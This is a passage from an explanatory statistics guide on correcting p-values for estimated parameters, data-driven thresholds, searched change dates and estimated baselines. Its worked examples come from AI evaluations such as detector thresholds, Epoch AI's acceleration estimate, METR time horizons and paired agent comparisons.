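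In *Asymptotic Distribution of P Values in Composite Null Models*, Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura (2000) call this p-value the plug-in p-value and show that it is conservative, even in large samples, whenever the statistic's expected value depends on the unknown parameters. The data then affect the p-value twice, because a surplus of high scores raises both the observed share and the simulated shares.

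Let σ²/n be the variance of the statistic, and let Ω/n be the part of this variance that fitting removes. For a one-sided test with a nominal level of 5%, the actual level in large samples is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

1.645 × σ/√(σ² − Ω)

If 0.8 is 1.645 standard deviations above the true mean, the earlier flag-rate calculation gives σ² = 0.0475 and Ω = 0.0106 + 0.0144 = 0.0250. The formula then gives 2.39, and the actual level is 0.8%.

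The loss can be much larger. In an example by Robins and colleagues, the null model makes each observation proportional to a known quantity, such as the length of a task, with an unknown slope. The test statistic measures the association between the observations and a second quantity, such as the task's difficulty. The more closely length and difficulty correlate, the more of the statistic's variation the fitted slope absorbs. The table gives the actual levels their formulas imply for several p-values at a nominal level of 5%.

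| p-value | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 2.9% | 0.008% |
| Posterior predictive | 1.7% | below 0.001% |
| Conditional plug-in | 7.7% | 24% |
| Partial posterior predictive | 5% | 5% |
| Conditional predictive | 5% | 5% |

With a correlation of 0.9, the plug-in test has only about 10% power against an effect that a correctly calibrated test on the same statistic would detect 80% of the time.

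The posterior predictive p-value is a Bayesian version of the plug-in p-value. Each simulation uses parameters drawn from their posterior distribution, which describes the uncertainty about them after seeing the data. The extra spread in the simulations makes the test even more conservative.

Bayarri and Berger (2000) proposed the partial posterior predictive and conditional predictive p-values to avoid using the same information twice. Both estimate the parameters only from the information that remains in the data once the test statistic is known. The partial posterior version computes the posterior from the probability of the data given the observed value of the statistic. The conditional predictive version finds the parameter estimate that maximizes this conditional probability, computes the posterior from that estimate alone, and simulates data with the estimate held at its observed value.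 Robins and colleagues prove that both p-values have the right level in large samples. The conditional plug-in p-value treats the same estimate as the true value, and is liberal because it ignores the estimate's uncertainty.

Bayarri and Berger's p-values can be difficult to compute. Robins and colleagues offer a simpler correction. They subtract the fitted model's prediction from the statistic, and do the same for each simulated dataset using a model refitted to that dataset. In the example, the statistic becomes the observed share above 0.8 minus the predicted share, and refitting now works as intended. If a full refit takes too long, it can be replaced by a single step of the fitting algorithm, starting from the original estimate.

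### Simulating the test itself

If a test's actual level is wrong by an unknown amount, the analyst can estimate it by running the whole test on simulated data. The double bootstrap does this, and Robins and colleagues credit it to Beran (1987):

1. Run the refitted Monte Carlo test on the real data and call its p-value p₀.
2. Simulate a dataset from the model fitted to the real data.
3. Treat this dataset as real and run the entire test on it, with its own fit and its own simulations, to get another p-value.
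4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B simulated p-values.
5. The final p-value is (1 + number of simulated p-values no larger than p₀)/(B + 1).

If the original test is conservative, small p-values are rare among the simulated ones, so even a p₀ of 0.12 may be among the lowest 5%. For the share of scores above 0.8, the large-sample formula makes the same correction without a second layer of simulation, changing a plug-in p-value of 0.12 to 0.04.

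The double bootstrap is still approximate, because it generates the first layer of datasets from estimated parameters. It assumes that the test's actual level is about the same at the estimated parameters as at the true ones, which is usually much safer than assuming that the actual level is 5%. The double bootstrap can fail near a boundary, though it had very little bias left at the tip of the cone.

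The main drawback is the amount of computation. A common recommendation is 1,000 datasets in the outer layer and 250 simulations for each, for a total of 251,000 simulated datasets. *Sequential Implementation of Monte Carlo Tests with Uniformly Bounded Resampling Risk* reduces this to 88,522 in one example by stopping simulations early. *Improving the Reliability of Bootstrap Tests* (Davidson and MacKinnon, 2000) estimates a bootstrap test's rejection rate without running the complete test on every simulated dataset.

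Dao and Genton, in *A Monte Carlo-Adjusted Goodness-of-Fit Test for Parametric Models Describing Spatial Point Patterns*, adjust the level of the test instead of the p-value. They test models of the locations of plants or cells. Their first step is a Monte Carlo test that simulates from the fitted model without refitting. They then repeat the test on each simulated dataset, fitting the model to that dataset and simulating from the new fit. For a nominal level of 5%, they find the value below which 5% of the resulting p-values lie, and reject the model if the p-value from the real data is no larger than that value.

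Dao and Genton checked the method by simulating 3,000 patterns from each of several models and testing the correct model on each pattern, using 100 simulations per layer. For a model of clustered points, the unadjusted test rejected 0.8% of the time at a nominal level of 5%, and the adjusted test 5.0%. For a model of points that repel one another, the adjustment raised the rejection rate from 2.6% to 6.8%, overshooting the nominal level. They attribute this to a poor estimate of the distance over which the points interact, so the second layer of simulation did not make up for a bad fit in the first. That model was also slow to fit, and a single test took about 21 minutes without the adjustment and 34 hours with it.

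The adjustment becomes unreliable at strict levels with few simulations. With 20 simulations per layer and a nominal level of 1%, the test rejected correct models 4.8% to 7.6% of the time. The strictest possible cut-off is the smallest of the 20 simulated p-values, and the real p-value is that low about one time in 20 even when the model is correct. With 100 simulations, the rejection rate was 0.8% to 1.5%.

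Baddeley, Hardegen and colleagues found the same weakness in two-stage tests more generally (*On two-stage Monte Carlo tests of composite hypotheses*, 2017). For a given number of simulations, the strictest significance level such a test can reach may be strongly biased. Their balanced independent two-stage test uses the same number of simulations in each stage and reuses none across stages, so the real p-value and the simulated ones come from the same procedure. If the null hypothesis has no unknown parameters, these p-values are exchangeable, and the test is exact at every level it can reach.

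The balanced test is approximate when the parameters are unknown, but Baddeley and colleagues report that it performs well. The R function *bits.test* implements it and generates n(n + 1) datasets for n simulations per stage. A test at the 5% level therefore needs at least 380 datasets (19 simulations per stage), and one at the 1% level needs 9,900 (99 per stage). Baddeley, Hardegen and Lawrence, in *bits.envelope*, recommend the balanced test over Dao and Genton's when the significance level is very small.

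### Taking the largest p-value

All these two-stage tests start from an estimate. An analyst who does not trust the estimate can use a maximized Monte Carlo test, which takes the largest p-value over all parameter values the null hypothesis allows.

Suppose an agent solves 3 of 100 tasks without a hint and 15 of 100 other tasks with one. The null hypothesis is that the hint makes no difference, so both groups have the same success rate, but it does not specify that rate. The test statistic is the difference of 12 successes. The p-value is the probability of a difference of 12 or more in favour of the hint, and it depends on the common rate:

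| Common success rate | p-value |
|---|---|
| 9% | 0.002 |
| 17.5% | 0.016 |
| 30% | 0.038 |
| 50% | 0.052 |

Simulating at the estimated common rate of 9% (18/200) gives p = 0.002. The largest p-value is 0.052, at a common rate of 50%, where the counts vary most. A test that uses the largest p-value therefore doesn't reject at the 5% level.

Dufour proves that the actual level of this test never exceeds the nominal level, for any sample size and number of simulations. The true rate is one of the allowed rates, so the largest p-value is at least the p-value at the true rate. If the null hypothesis is true, the p-value at the true rate is 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, so the same holds for the largest p-value. The argument does not require continuity or a good estimate, so the test also works at boundaries.

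Maximizing in this way often greatly reduces power. If the true common rate is 9%, the maximized test in this example has an actual level of only about 0.1%. Hoang and Dickhaus (2022) give two reasons why p-values for such binomial problems are conservative: counts can only be whole numbers, and the true rate may differ from the least favourable one, which is 50% here.

The laboratory can prevent much of this loss by dividing the difference by its estimated standard error. The p-value at a common rate of 50% is then about 0.002 instead of 0.052. The standardized difference is nearly pivotal, so the assumed rate matters much less.

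With several unknown parameters, the search for the largest p-value can take a lot of computing, and the guarantee holds only if the search finds the maximum. Dufour recommends using the same random numbers at every parameter value. The simulated p-value still changes in small jumps, so the search needs a method that doesn't rely on derivatives, such as simulated annealing. The analyst can skip the search if the p-value at the estimate is above 0.05, because the largest p-value must then be above 0.05 too.

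### Searching only plausible values

With 18 successes in 200 attempts, a common rate of 50% is extremely implausible. Berger and Boos (1994) therefore search only a confidence set for the unknown parameters and add the probability that the set misses the truth:

p = largest p-value in the confidence set + β

where β is one minus the confidence level. For β = 0.001, the 99.9% confidence interval for the common rate ends at about 17.5%. The largest p-value within it is 0.016, so p = 0.017, and the laboratory rejects the null hypothesis.

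This test can reject wrongly only if the confidence set misses the true rate, which has probability at most β, or if the p-value at the true rate is at most 0.05 − β, which has probability at most 0.05 − β. The probability of a wrong rejection is therefore at most 5%. This guarantee requires the analyst to choose β in advance and use a confidence set that has the stated coverage. A large-sample interval that covers the true rate too rarely near zero would undermine the guarantee where it is most useful.

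Dufour proves a large-sample version in which the miss probability goes to zero as the sample grows. It still holds if the statistic's distribution jumps as the parameters change, because the search covers both sides of the jump. *Testing Sign Agreement* (2026) uses the same idea for a null hypothesis about the signs of two effects. Its test allocates part of the 5% to a confidence region and the rest to a bootstrap test within that region. In simulations, it had higher average power than a combination of two one-sided bootstrap tests.

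### Conditioning on a sufficient statistic

In the hint example, the laboratory can use Fisher's exact test, which doesn't require an estimate of the unknown rate. If the hint has no effect, any 18 of the 200 attempts are equally likely to be the successes, whatever the common rate is. The probability that 15 or more of the 18 fall in the group with the hint is then 0.0026, which is strong evidence that the hint helps.

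The total number of successes is a sufficient statistic for the common rate: once the total is known, the rest of the data carries no further information about the rate. In general, the analyst simulates only datasets with the same sufficient statistic as the real data and ranks the observed result among them. The ranking argument then applies exactly, except that ties make the test slightly conservative.

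Few complicated models have a useful sufficient statistic. Dao and Genton note that the number of points is sufficient when points are scattered completely at random, but that most other spatial models have no known usable sufficient statistic. Approximate co-sufficient sampling, which Barber and Janson published in 2022, instead conditions on a slightly randomized estimate of the parameters. It works for many more models, but its level is only approximately correct.

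### Choosing a remedy

The choice depends on how the statistic varies with the unknown parameters and on how many datasets the analyst can simulate. In the table, B is the number of simulations in a single-stage test.

| Situation | Remedy | Actual level | Simulated datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statistic is nearly pivotal and the parameters are far from any boundary | Refitted Monte Carlo test | Approximately nominal | B |
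| The expected value of the statistic changes with the parameters | Subtract the fitted model's prediction, then refit on every dataset | Nominal in large samples | B |
| The refitted test may be inaccurate, but the model is quick to fit | Double bootstrap | Usually closer to nominal | About 250,000 at the usual settings |
| The same, with few simulations or a strict level | Balanced two-stage test | Approximately nominal | n(n + 1) for n per stage |
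| A parameter may be at or near a boundary, and a reliable confidence set exists | Largest p-value in the confidence set, plus β | At most nominal | B for each parameter value tried |
| No reliable confidence set exists, or the range of parameter values is small | Largest p-value over all allowed values | At most nominal, often far below | B for each parameter value tried |
| The model has a usable sufficient statistic | Condition on that statistic | Exact apart from ties | B, or none if a formula exists |

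## Testing after choosing the cut-off that shows the largest difference

Choosing the threshold with the largest effect and then testing on the same data inflates the false positive rate, often by a wide margin. In an ordinary evaluation of a detector, a test with a nominal level of 5% can reject a true null hypothesis more than a third of the time.

### Choosing a threshold with Youden's J

Suppose a laboratory uses a detector to score 200 control transcripts and 200 test transcripts. At any threshold, Youden's J is the true positive rate (the share of test transcripts that the detector flags) minus the false positive rate (the share of control transcripts that it flags). Laboratories often try every threshold and keep the one with the highest J.

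If the detector is useless, both groups' scores come from the same distribution. As the threshold moves down past the 400 scores, from highest to lowest, J rises by 1/200 at each test transcript and falls by 1/200 at each control transcript. J therefore follows a random walk that starts and ends at zero, and the laboratory reports the highest point of that walk.

That highest point is also the one-sided, two-sample version of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap in one direction between the cumulative distributions of two samples. For groups of n and m transcripts, its distribution in large samples is

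P(maximum J > j) ≈ exp(−2x²), where x = j√(nm/(n + m))

With 200 transcripts in each group, the square root is 10, so x = 10j.

A naive test treats the chosen threshold as if it had been fixed in advance. The standard error of the difference is then at most 0.05, so a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects when J exceeds 1.645 × 0.05 = 0.082. But the maximum J of a useless detector exceeds 0.082 with probability exp(−2 × 0.822²), or 26%. The test's actual level is at least this high, because the standard error is below 0.05 at thresholds that flag few or most of the transcripts, so smaller differences count as significant there.

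Setting exp(−2x²) to 0.05 gives x = 1.224, so the correct critical value of J is 0.122. With 200 transcripts per group, J moves in steps of 0.005, so the laboratory needs a J of at least 0.125. The table shows how the numbers change with group size.

| Transcripts per group | Average maximum J of a useless detector | Naive 5% cut-off | Correct 5% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.125 | 0.164 | 0.245 |
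| 200 | 0.063 | 0.082 | 0.122 |
| 1,000 | 0.028 | 0.037 | 0.055 |

All the columns shrink at the same rate, so the naive test gives false positives just as often with 1,000 transcripts as with 50. Searching also reduces power. For the same observed difference to be significant, a laboratory that searches for its threshold needs about 2.2 times as many transcripts as one that fixed it in advance.

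Suppose the best threshold flags 108 of the 200 test transcripts and 88 of the 200 control transcripts, so J is 0.10. The naive p-value is 0.023, but the correct one is exp(−2), or 0.135.

### Shuffling the labels and choosing again

The formula only covers a search over every threshold for the highest J. A permutation test covers almost any search that a computer can repeat:

1. Choose the threshold on the real data and record the maximum J.
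2. Shuffle the labels "control" and "test" among the 400 transcripts, leaving the scores as they are.
3. Choose the threshold again on the shuffled data and record the new maximum J.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are, say, 999 shuffled values.
5. Rank the real value among them and compute the p-value as in any Monte Carlo test.

If the labels make no difference, the real labelling is one more random shuffle, so by the ranking argument the test is exact apart from ties. The laboratory doesn't need to know anything about the distribution of the scores.

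Step 3 is equivalent to refitting. If the laboratory shuffles the labels but keeps the threshold it chose on the real data, it gets roughly the naive p-value of 0.023 again. The repeated search also has to include any other choice the laboratory made by looking at the result, such as a separate threshold for each type of task or the best of several prompts.

The shuffles must preserve the structure of the data. If each test transcript has a matching control transcript from the same task, the laboratory should swap labels only within pairs. If one task contributes 20 transcripts to a single condition, all 20 should get the same label in each shuffle. Shuffling them separately would treat them as independent, and the test would again produce too many false positives.

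A significant result means that the two sets of scores differ at some threshold. Even then, the maximum J tends to overstate how well the detector will do on new transcripts, because the search is more likely to pick a threshold where chance has increased the difference.

### "Optimal" cut-points in medicine

Medical researchers ran into this problem decades ago. To find out whether a tumour marker predicts survival, they would often divide patients into a high group and a low group at whichever level of the marker gave the smallest p-value. Miller and Siegmund (1982), in *Maximally Selected Chi Square Statistics*, worked out how small that p-value tends to be by chance. If the researcher considers every cut-point except those that leave less than a share ε of the patients in one group, the corrected p-value is approximately

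p ≈ φ(z) × [(z − 1/z) × ln((1 − ε)²/ε²) + 4/z]

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and z is the number of standard errors that corresponds to the smallest two-sided p-value. With ε = 10%, a smallest p-value of 0.05 becomes 0.49 after correction, 0.01 becomes 0.16, and 0.001 becomes 0.025. A corrected p-value of 0.05 requires a smallest p-value of about 0.002. For a one-sided test, the formula is divided by two. For the detector, with thresholds that flag between 10% and 90% of the transcripts, this gives an actual level of about 36% for the naive test.

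Altman, Lausen and colleagues (1994), in *Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors*, gave clinicians a simpler version for ε = 10%, in which the corrected value is −1.63p(1 + 2.35 ln p). They also found 19 different cut-points in published studies of a single breast cancer marker, the share of tumour cells that are copying their DNA. Researchers had used some of these cut-points only because they were "optimal" in one dataset. Results at so many different cut-points are hard to combine, even if each study reports its numbers honestly.

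Choosing the cut-off on the same data also biases estimates of accuracy when the marker really works. In *Bias in Sensitivity and Specificity Caused by Data-Driven Selection of Optimal Cutoff Values*, Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008) simulated a diagnostic test that correctly classifies 84% of sick people and 84% of healthy people. When they chose the cut-off by Youden's J, both rates appeared to be about 90% in samples of 40 and about 86% in samples of 200. The true J was 0.68, but the estimates were about 0.80 and 0.72. The bias is much smaller than for a useless detector because a good test has a fairly clear best cut-off and noise has less effect on the search.

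### Thresholds for detecting AI-written text

The distinction between strong and weak detectors also matters in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), a University of Chicago working paper. It compares three commercial detectors and one open-source detector on 1,992 human passages from six genres and an equal number of passages from each of four language models. For the headline error rates, Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that maximizes Youden's J for each detector and genre, using the same passages on which they measured the errors. They say that this gives each detector the chance to perform at its best. They also report error rates at fixed thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9.

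The choice of threshold hardly matters for Pangram, the strongest detector. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, it flagged none of the human passages and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI passages, depending on the language model. Searching over thresholds would be very unlikely to produce such a separation by chance.

The second detector, OriginalityAI, missed about 0.8% of the passages by Claude Opus 4 with the chosen thresholds, averaged over the genres, and 37% at a fixed threshold of 0.5. Selection bias of the kind Leeflang and colleagues measured would explain a few percentage points of the difference at most. The larger reason is probably that the detector's scores run on different scales in different genres, since the chosen threshold is 0.003 for novels and 0.72 for résumés. A school or publisher would need its own labelled passages in each genre to get near the lower error rate.

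For the open-source detector, a version of the RoBERTa language model, accounting for the choice of threshold can change the conclusion. On news articles, with 300 passages in each group, it flagged 85.7% of the passages by GPT-4.1 and 77.8% of the human ones, so J is about 0.08. If we treat the passages as independent, the naive one-sided p-value is 0.006, but the formula for a searched threshold gives 0.15. A measure that doesn't depend on a threshold also gives no evidence that the detector works here, since a random AI article scored higher than a random human one only 47% of the time. Jabarian and Imas reject this detector for high-stakes use anyway, so the missing correction doesn't undermine their conclusions. It would matter if someone cited that J as evidence that the detector works on news.

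### Searching for the best alignment

Computing a measure of similarity can also involve a search. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, asked 37 language models to fill in workplace questionnaires in the role of real Lithuanian employees, and compared the answers with those of 263 human employees. One question was whether the models' answers have the same underlying structure as the human ones. In a questionnaire on work engagement, for example, the answers to some items tend to rise and fall together because those items measure the same trait. Factor analysis estimates these groups of items, and a coefficient called Tucker's φ measures how closely the results of two factor analyses match, where 1 is a perfect match.

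Factor analysis does not fix the order, sign or rotation of the factors, so a researcher normally has to align two solutions before comparing them. Choosing the alignment with the best match raises φ even when the two solutions have nothing in common. A φ that looks high may therefore be no higher than chance would produce.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compare φ with the values obtained after shuffling the questionnaire's items. For 10 of the 37 models, φ on the engagement questionnaire fell within the shuffled range, so those models gave no clear evidence of having reproduced the human structure. This comparison accounts for the search only if the alignment is redone after each shuffle. If the alignment were held fixed, the shuffled values would be too low and too many models would appear to match the human answers, so the true number of failures could only be higher than 10.

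### When the date of a change is unknown

The same problem arises when looking for a break in a trend, with dates in place of scores. An analyst who suspects that progress sped up tries many dates and keeps the one where separate lines before and after it fit the data best. If the analyst then tests for a change at that date as if it had been chosen in advance, the test will find a change too often when there was none.

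Davies (1977), in *Hypothesis Testing When a Nuisance Parameter Is Present Only Under the Alternative*, explained why the standard theory fails here. A common test statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood from adding the change to the model. For a change at a known date, it follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom in large samples, and the 5% critical value is 3.84. When the date is estimated, counting it as one more parameter does not fix the problem, because the theory assumes that every parameter has a true value to which its estimate converges as the data grow. If there was no change, the date has no true value, and its estimate is simply the point where the noise looks most like a change.

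Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, tabulated critical values for the largest statistic over all dates. If one coefficient may change anywhere in the middle 70% of the sample, the 5% critical value is 8.85 (8.68 in his more accurate 2003 table). An analyst who instead uses 3.84, the critical value for a date fixed in advance, will find a change roughly 40% of the time in data that contain none.

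Andrews's values do not apply to some models, including a straight trend over time that bends at an unknown date. Hansen (1996), in *Inference When a Nuisance Parameter Is Not Identified Under the Null Hypothesis*, replaces the table with a simulation that uses the analyst's own data. The simulation multiplies each observation's contribution to the statistic by a fresh random number, recomputes the statistic at every candidate date, and keeps the largest value. Repeating this gives the distribution against which to judge the observed maximum, at least in large samples.

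In small samples, a refitted Monte Carlo test works if the analyst assumes a distribution for the errors. The analyst fits a single straight line to the data, simulates datasets around it, and repeats the search over all dates in each one. If the errors are independent and normal with equal variance, the test is exact because the line's intercept, its slope and the error variance cancel out of the statistic.

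### Epoch AI's acceleration in April 2024

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards.

Epoch found the date by searching. It took the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025, and tried 5,000 candidate dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the release dates. For each candidate, it fitted two line segments that meet at that date. April 8, 2024 gave the smallest squared error.

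Epoch AI checks whether the bend is real in two ways, neither of which is a significance test that allows for the search over dates. The first compares the two-segment model with a single line using AIC and BIC, two scores that combine closeness of fit with a penalty for extra parameters. Lower is better, and the two-segment model scores lower on both, with 43.6 against 48.8 on AIC and 47.0 against 50.4 on BIC. But both calculations count the date as one ordinary parameter, which Davies showed to be invalid. Epoch also resampled the data 2,000 times, and the two-segment model had the lower AIC in 90% of the resamples. Because the resamples are drawn from the original data, they carry over any bend in it, including one due to chance. The 90% figure therefore measures how stable the result is and is little guide to how often a straight trend would produce it.

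The published AIC values are enough for a rough test. AIC is −2 times the log-likelihood plus 2 points per parameter. The single line has two parameters and an AIC of 48.8, and the bent line has four parameters and an AIC of 43.6. The bent line therefore lowers −2 times the log-likelihood by (48.8 − 4) − (43.6 − 8) = 9.2. With 17 data points, this corresponds to a t-statistic of 3.17 with 14 degrees of freedom. If the date of the bend had been fixed in advance, p would be 0.007.

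To allow for the search, we can use a geometric argument that Harold Hotelling published in 1939. As the candidate date moves, the shape of the bend changes, and noise gets another chance to resemble it. The total change in shape can be expressed as an angle. For Epoch's 17 release dates and its search range, the angle is about 3.66 radians. If the errors are independent, normal and equally large, then

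p ≤ P(|T| > 3.17) + (3.66/π) × (1 + 3.17²/14)^(−6.5) ≈ 0.007 + 0.035 ≈ 0.04

where T has a t-distribution with 14 degrees of freedom. So the acceleration remains significant at the 5% level, but only just. In the units of the 9.2, the critical value is about 8.7.

The same calculation shows that AIC gives little protection against a false bend after a search. AIC selects the bend whenever the gain exceeds 4, and BIC does so whenever the gain exceeds 5.7. On a perfectly straight trend with these release dates, AIC could select a bend up to 33% of the time and BIC up to 17% of the time.

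The p-value of 0.04 is uncertain because the assumptions about the errors are doubtful. The confidence interval is 27 points wide for Gopher, the earliest of the 17 models, but 5 points wide for OpenAI's o3. Each record also has to be higher than the one before, so the errors aren't independent. A better test would simulate all the model releases around a constant trend with realistic errors, pick out the records, and search for a cut-off date.

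The result also depends heavily on a few early models. Epoch says its conclusions don't change substantially without the data from before 2023. If we drop the four record-setting models from that period, the bend becomes much more significant, with p below 0.01 after allowing for the search. But GPT-4, released in March 2023, is then the only model from before 2024. A straight line through the other 12 models, treating GPT-4 as an outlier, fits at least as well as the best bend. Without the four older models, we therefore can't distinguish a change of pace in 2024 from a single model that scored unusually high for its release date. The older models support a change of pace, but their scores are the least certain.

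*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method behind the index, measured a false positive rate, but for a different rule, which reports an acceleration if the slope after the estimated break is more than twice the slope before it. On simulated data with no acceleration, this rule raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the amount of noise and the length of the observation window. The paper therefore recommends the rule only for flagging possible accelerations for further investigation.

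On the real data, the ratio was 1.95, just short of the required 2. Ratios above 2 are common in the simulations without any acceleration, so 1.95 is weak evidence of acceleration by itself. This doesn't contradict the p-value of 0.04, because a ratio of slopes ignores how precisely the data determine each slope. If the early slope is close to zero, the ratio can be huge even when the change is well within the noise. Replacing 2 with the ratio that only 5% of the simulated datasets exceed would correct the false positive rate, but the rule would still be weak.

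### Splitting by type of model instead of by date

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) depends less on a date chosen by searching the data. It fits eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and judges each curve by how well it predicts later data not used to fit it. On three of the measures, separate lines for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and all other models described the data best. The reasoning models had a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, an index based on unusual machine learning tasks, showed no acceleration, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

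Whether a model is a reasoning model depends on how it works, so the analyst cannot move the boundary to maximize the difference. There is still some choice in which distinction to test, and researchers already knew about the jump when they chose this one. Epoch AI also dropped data points one at a time to see whether the ranking of the curves changed, and notes that this is an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

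A later page by Epoch AI uses the same split and starts the faster trend in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. It puts progress since then at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. This date comes from an outside event, and the faster pace has continued among models released since then. When an analyst takes the date from a product launch, the usual critical value of 3.84 is much closer to correct than when the date is found by searching the scores.

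### METR's doubling times

METR, which evaluates AI agents, measures their progress by time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the time horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019. They wrote that the trend may have accelerated since 2024, based partly on o3 being above the long-run trend (p = 0.006).

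This p-value is for o3 alone. If the test had been run on whichever of the 12 frontier models stood furthest above the line, a p-value this small would turn up by chance about 7% of the time. But o3 was the natural model to check because it was the newest, so correcting for all 12 is probably too harsh.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, using a larger set of tasks. METR chose the two starting years for different reasons. It started in 2023 because it had not rerun any older models on the new tasks, so that choice did not depend on how fast the trend looks from that year. The 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, well below the 196-day doubling time since 2019. However, the interval comes from resampling tasks and runs, so it does not cover the scatter of models around the trend line.

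METR gives no reason for choosing 2024, no interval, and no test of whether the pace changed. Kwa and colleagues had already identified a possible acceleration in that year. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the team's early estimate of the faster pace rested on only six data points, and the new figures confirm it.

The confirmation is only partial. Models released after Kwa and colleagues named 2024 are a fair test of that date, because nobody could have chosen it to fit them. But the 89-day figure is also based on the models from 2024 and early 2025 that led them to choose it. A clean test would compare only the later models with the older trend. The correction for the choice of year should be modest, because there are only a few calendar years to choose from, whereas Epoch searched 5,000 dates.

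Epoch AI searched METR's data for a break, found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, and took this as support for the break in its own index. This agreement would be strong evidence if the two measures had independent errors, but *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that both accelerations may come from a shared measurement artefact, since people build benchmarks with current models in mind. Repeating the search on data simulated without a break can show that the observed break is too large to be noise. It can't distinguish a real acceleration from this kind of artefact, because either would bend the real trend but not the simulated one.

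## Testing against a baseline that was itself estimated

A baseline can distort a test even if nobody searched the data for it. Most baselines are averages over a limited number of questions, transcripts or people, so they have chance error, which a test leaves out if it treats the baseline as known.

In the pressure experiment, 17 flags among 200 transcripts gave p = 0.024 against a known baseline of 5%. If the 5% is instead estimated from 200 unpressured transcripts with 10 flags, p rises to about 0.08.

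### The size of the error

Let the new model's average score come from n items and the baseline from m different items, and let the score on each item have variance σ². If the two systems are equally good, the variance of the difference between their averages is

σ²/n + σ²/m = (σ²/n) × (1 + n/m)

A test that treats the baseline as known uses only σ²/n as the variance of the difference. At a nominal two-sided level of 5%, it rejects when the difference exceeds 1.96 assumed standard deviations, which is only 1.96/√(1 + n/m) true standard deviations.

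| Baseline items for each item of the new model | True variance divided by assumed variance | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 25.8% |
| 1 | 2 | 16.6% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 11.0% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 6.2% |
| 100 | 1.01 | 5.1% |

The level depends only on the ratio of the sample sizes, so with equal samples it is 16.6% whether each has 100 items or 100,000. An ordinary two-sample test corrects the level by using the variance of both samples. A Monte Carlo test also corrects it if every simulated dataset includes a new baseline sample.

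Both remedies require the size of the baseline sample, which publications often omit. For human baselines, the number of people matters as well as the number of answers. If five experts answer 100 questions each, the 500 answers are not independent, because each expert's skill affects all 100 of their answers.

### When both systems answer the same questions

In most AI evaluations, the new model and the baseline model answer the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. If r is the correlation between their scores across questions, the difference on a single question has variance

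σ² + σ² − 2rσ² = 2(1 − r)σ²

The true variance is therefore 2(1 − r) times the assumed one, so without r we can't tell whether the p-value is too small or too large. At r = 0.5 the ratio is 1, and the test that ignores the baseline's error happens to have the correct level. The test is liberal at lower r, with an actual level of 12.1% at r = 0.2, and conservative at higher r, with 0.2% at r = 0.8.

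A paired test avoids the problem because it doesn't need r. The analyst subtracts the baseline's score from the new model's score on each question, then divides the average difference by its standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. The paired t-test compares this ratio to a t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

For tasks that an agent either solves or doesn't, the usual paired test is McNemar's. Suppose an old agent solves 120 of 200 tasks and a new one solves 132, including 114 that both solve. The new agent alone solves 18 tasks and the old agent alone solves 6. The other 176 tasks had the same outcome for both, so they don't help show which agent is better. If the agents are equally good, each of the 24 tasks that only one agent solved was equally likely to be solved by either one. The p-value is therefore the probability that 24 tosses of a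 fair coin split 18 to 6 or more unevenly, which is 0.023. The mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split to make the test less conservative, gives 0.015.

Treating the old agent's 60% as known gives p = 0.08 for the same data, and treating the two sets of results as independent samples gives p = 0.21. The two sets have a correlation of 0.75, so both tests miss an improvement that the paired test detects.

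Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared many such methods in simulations of small evaluations and built the results into a Python package, evalstats. For a single paired comparison on 15 to 100 items, the package uses the mid-p version of McNemar's test for pass/fail results and, for graded scores, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size. Arawjo advises against most bootstrap confidence intervals for samples this small. On paired pass/fail data, none of the bootstrap methods reached 95% coverage even with 100 items.

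Pairing accounts for the correlation between two systems' scores on the same question, but not for correlation between questions. If 20 questions are variants of one task, the analyst should average their scores and treat the task as a single item.

### The best of several prompts

Before comparing a model with a baseline, evaluators often try several prompts and keep the one with the highest score. If ten prompts are all exactly as good as a known baseline, and their scores are independent, the probability that at least one passes a one-sided 5% test is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the baseline is instead estimated from an equally large independent sample, but the test treats it as known, the probability is about 46%. If the test uses the correct variance for each comparison but ignores the selection, the probability is still about 25%.

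If the scores are independent and the baseline is known, the corrected p-value for the best of k prompts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is its uncorrected p-value. With ten prompts, the best one needs p ≤ 0.0051 to be significant at the 5% level. When all the prompts are tested on the same questions, their scores are usually correlated and this correction is too strict. A permutation test that repeats the selection solves this problem, as it does for a threshold chosen by Youden's J. Each permutation shuffles the scores among the candidate prompts and the baseline within each question, then selects the best prompt again.

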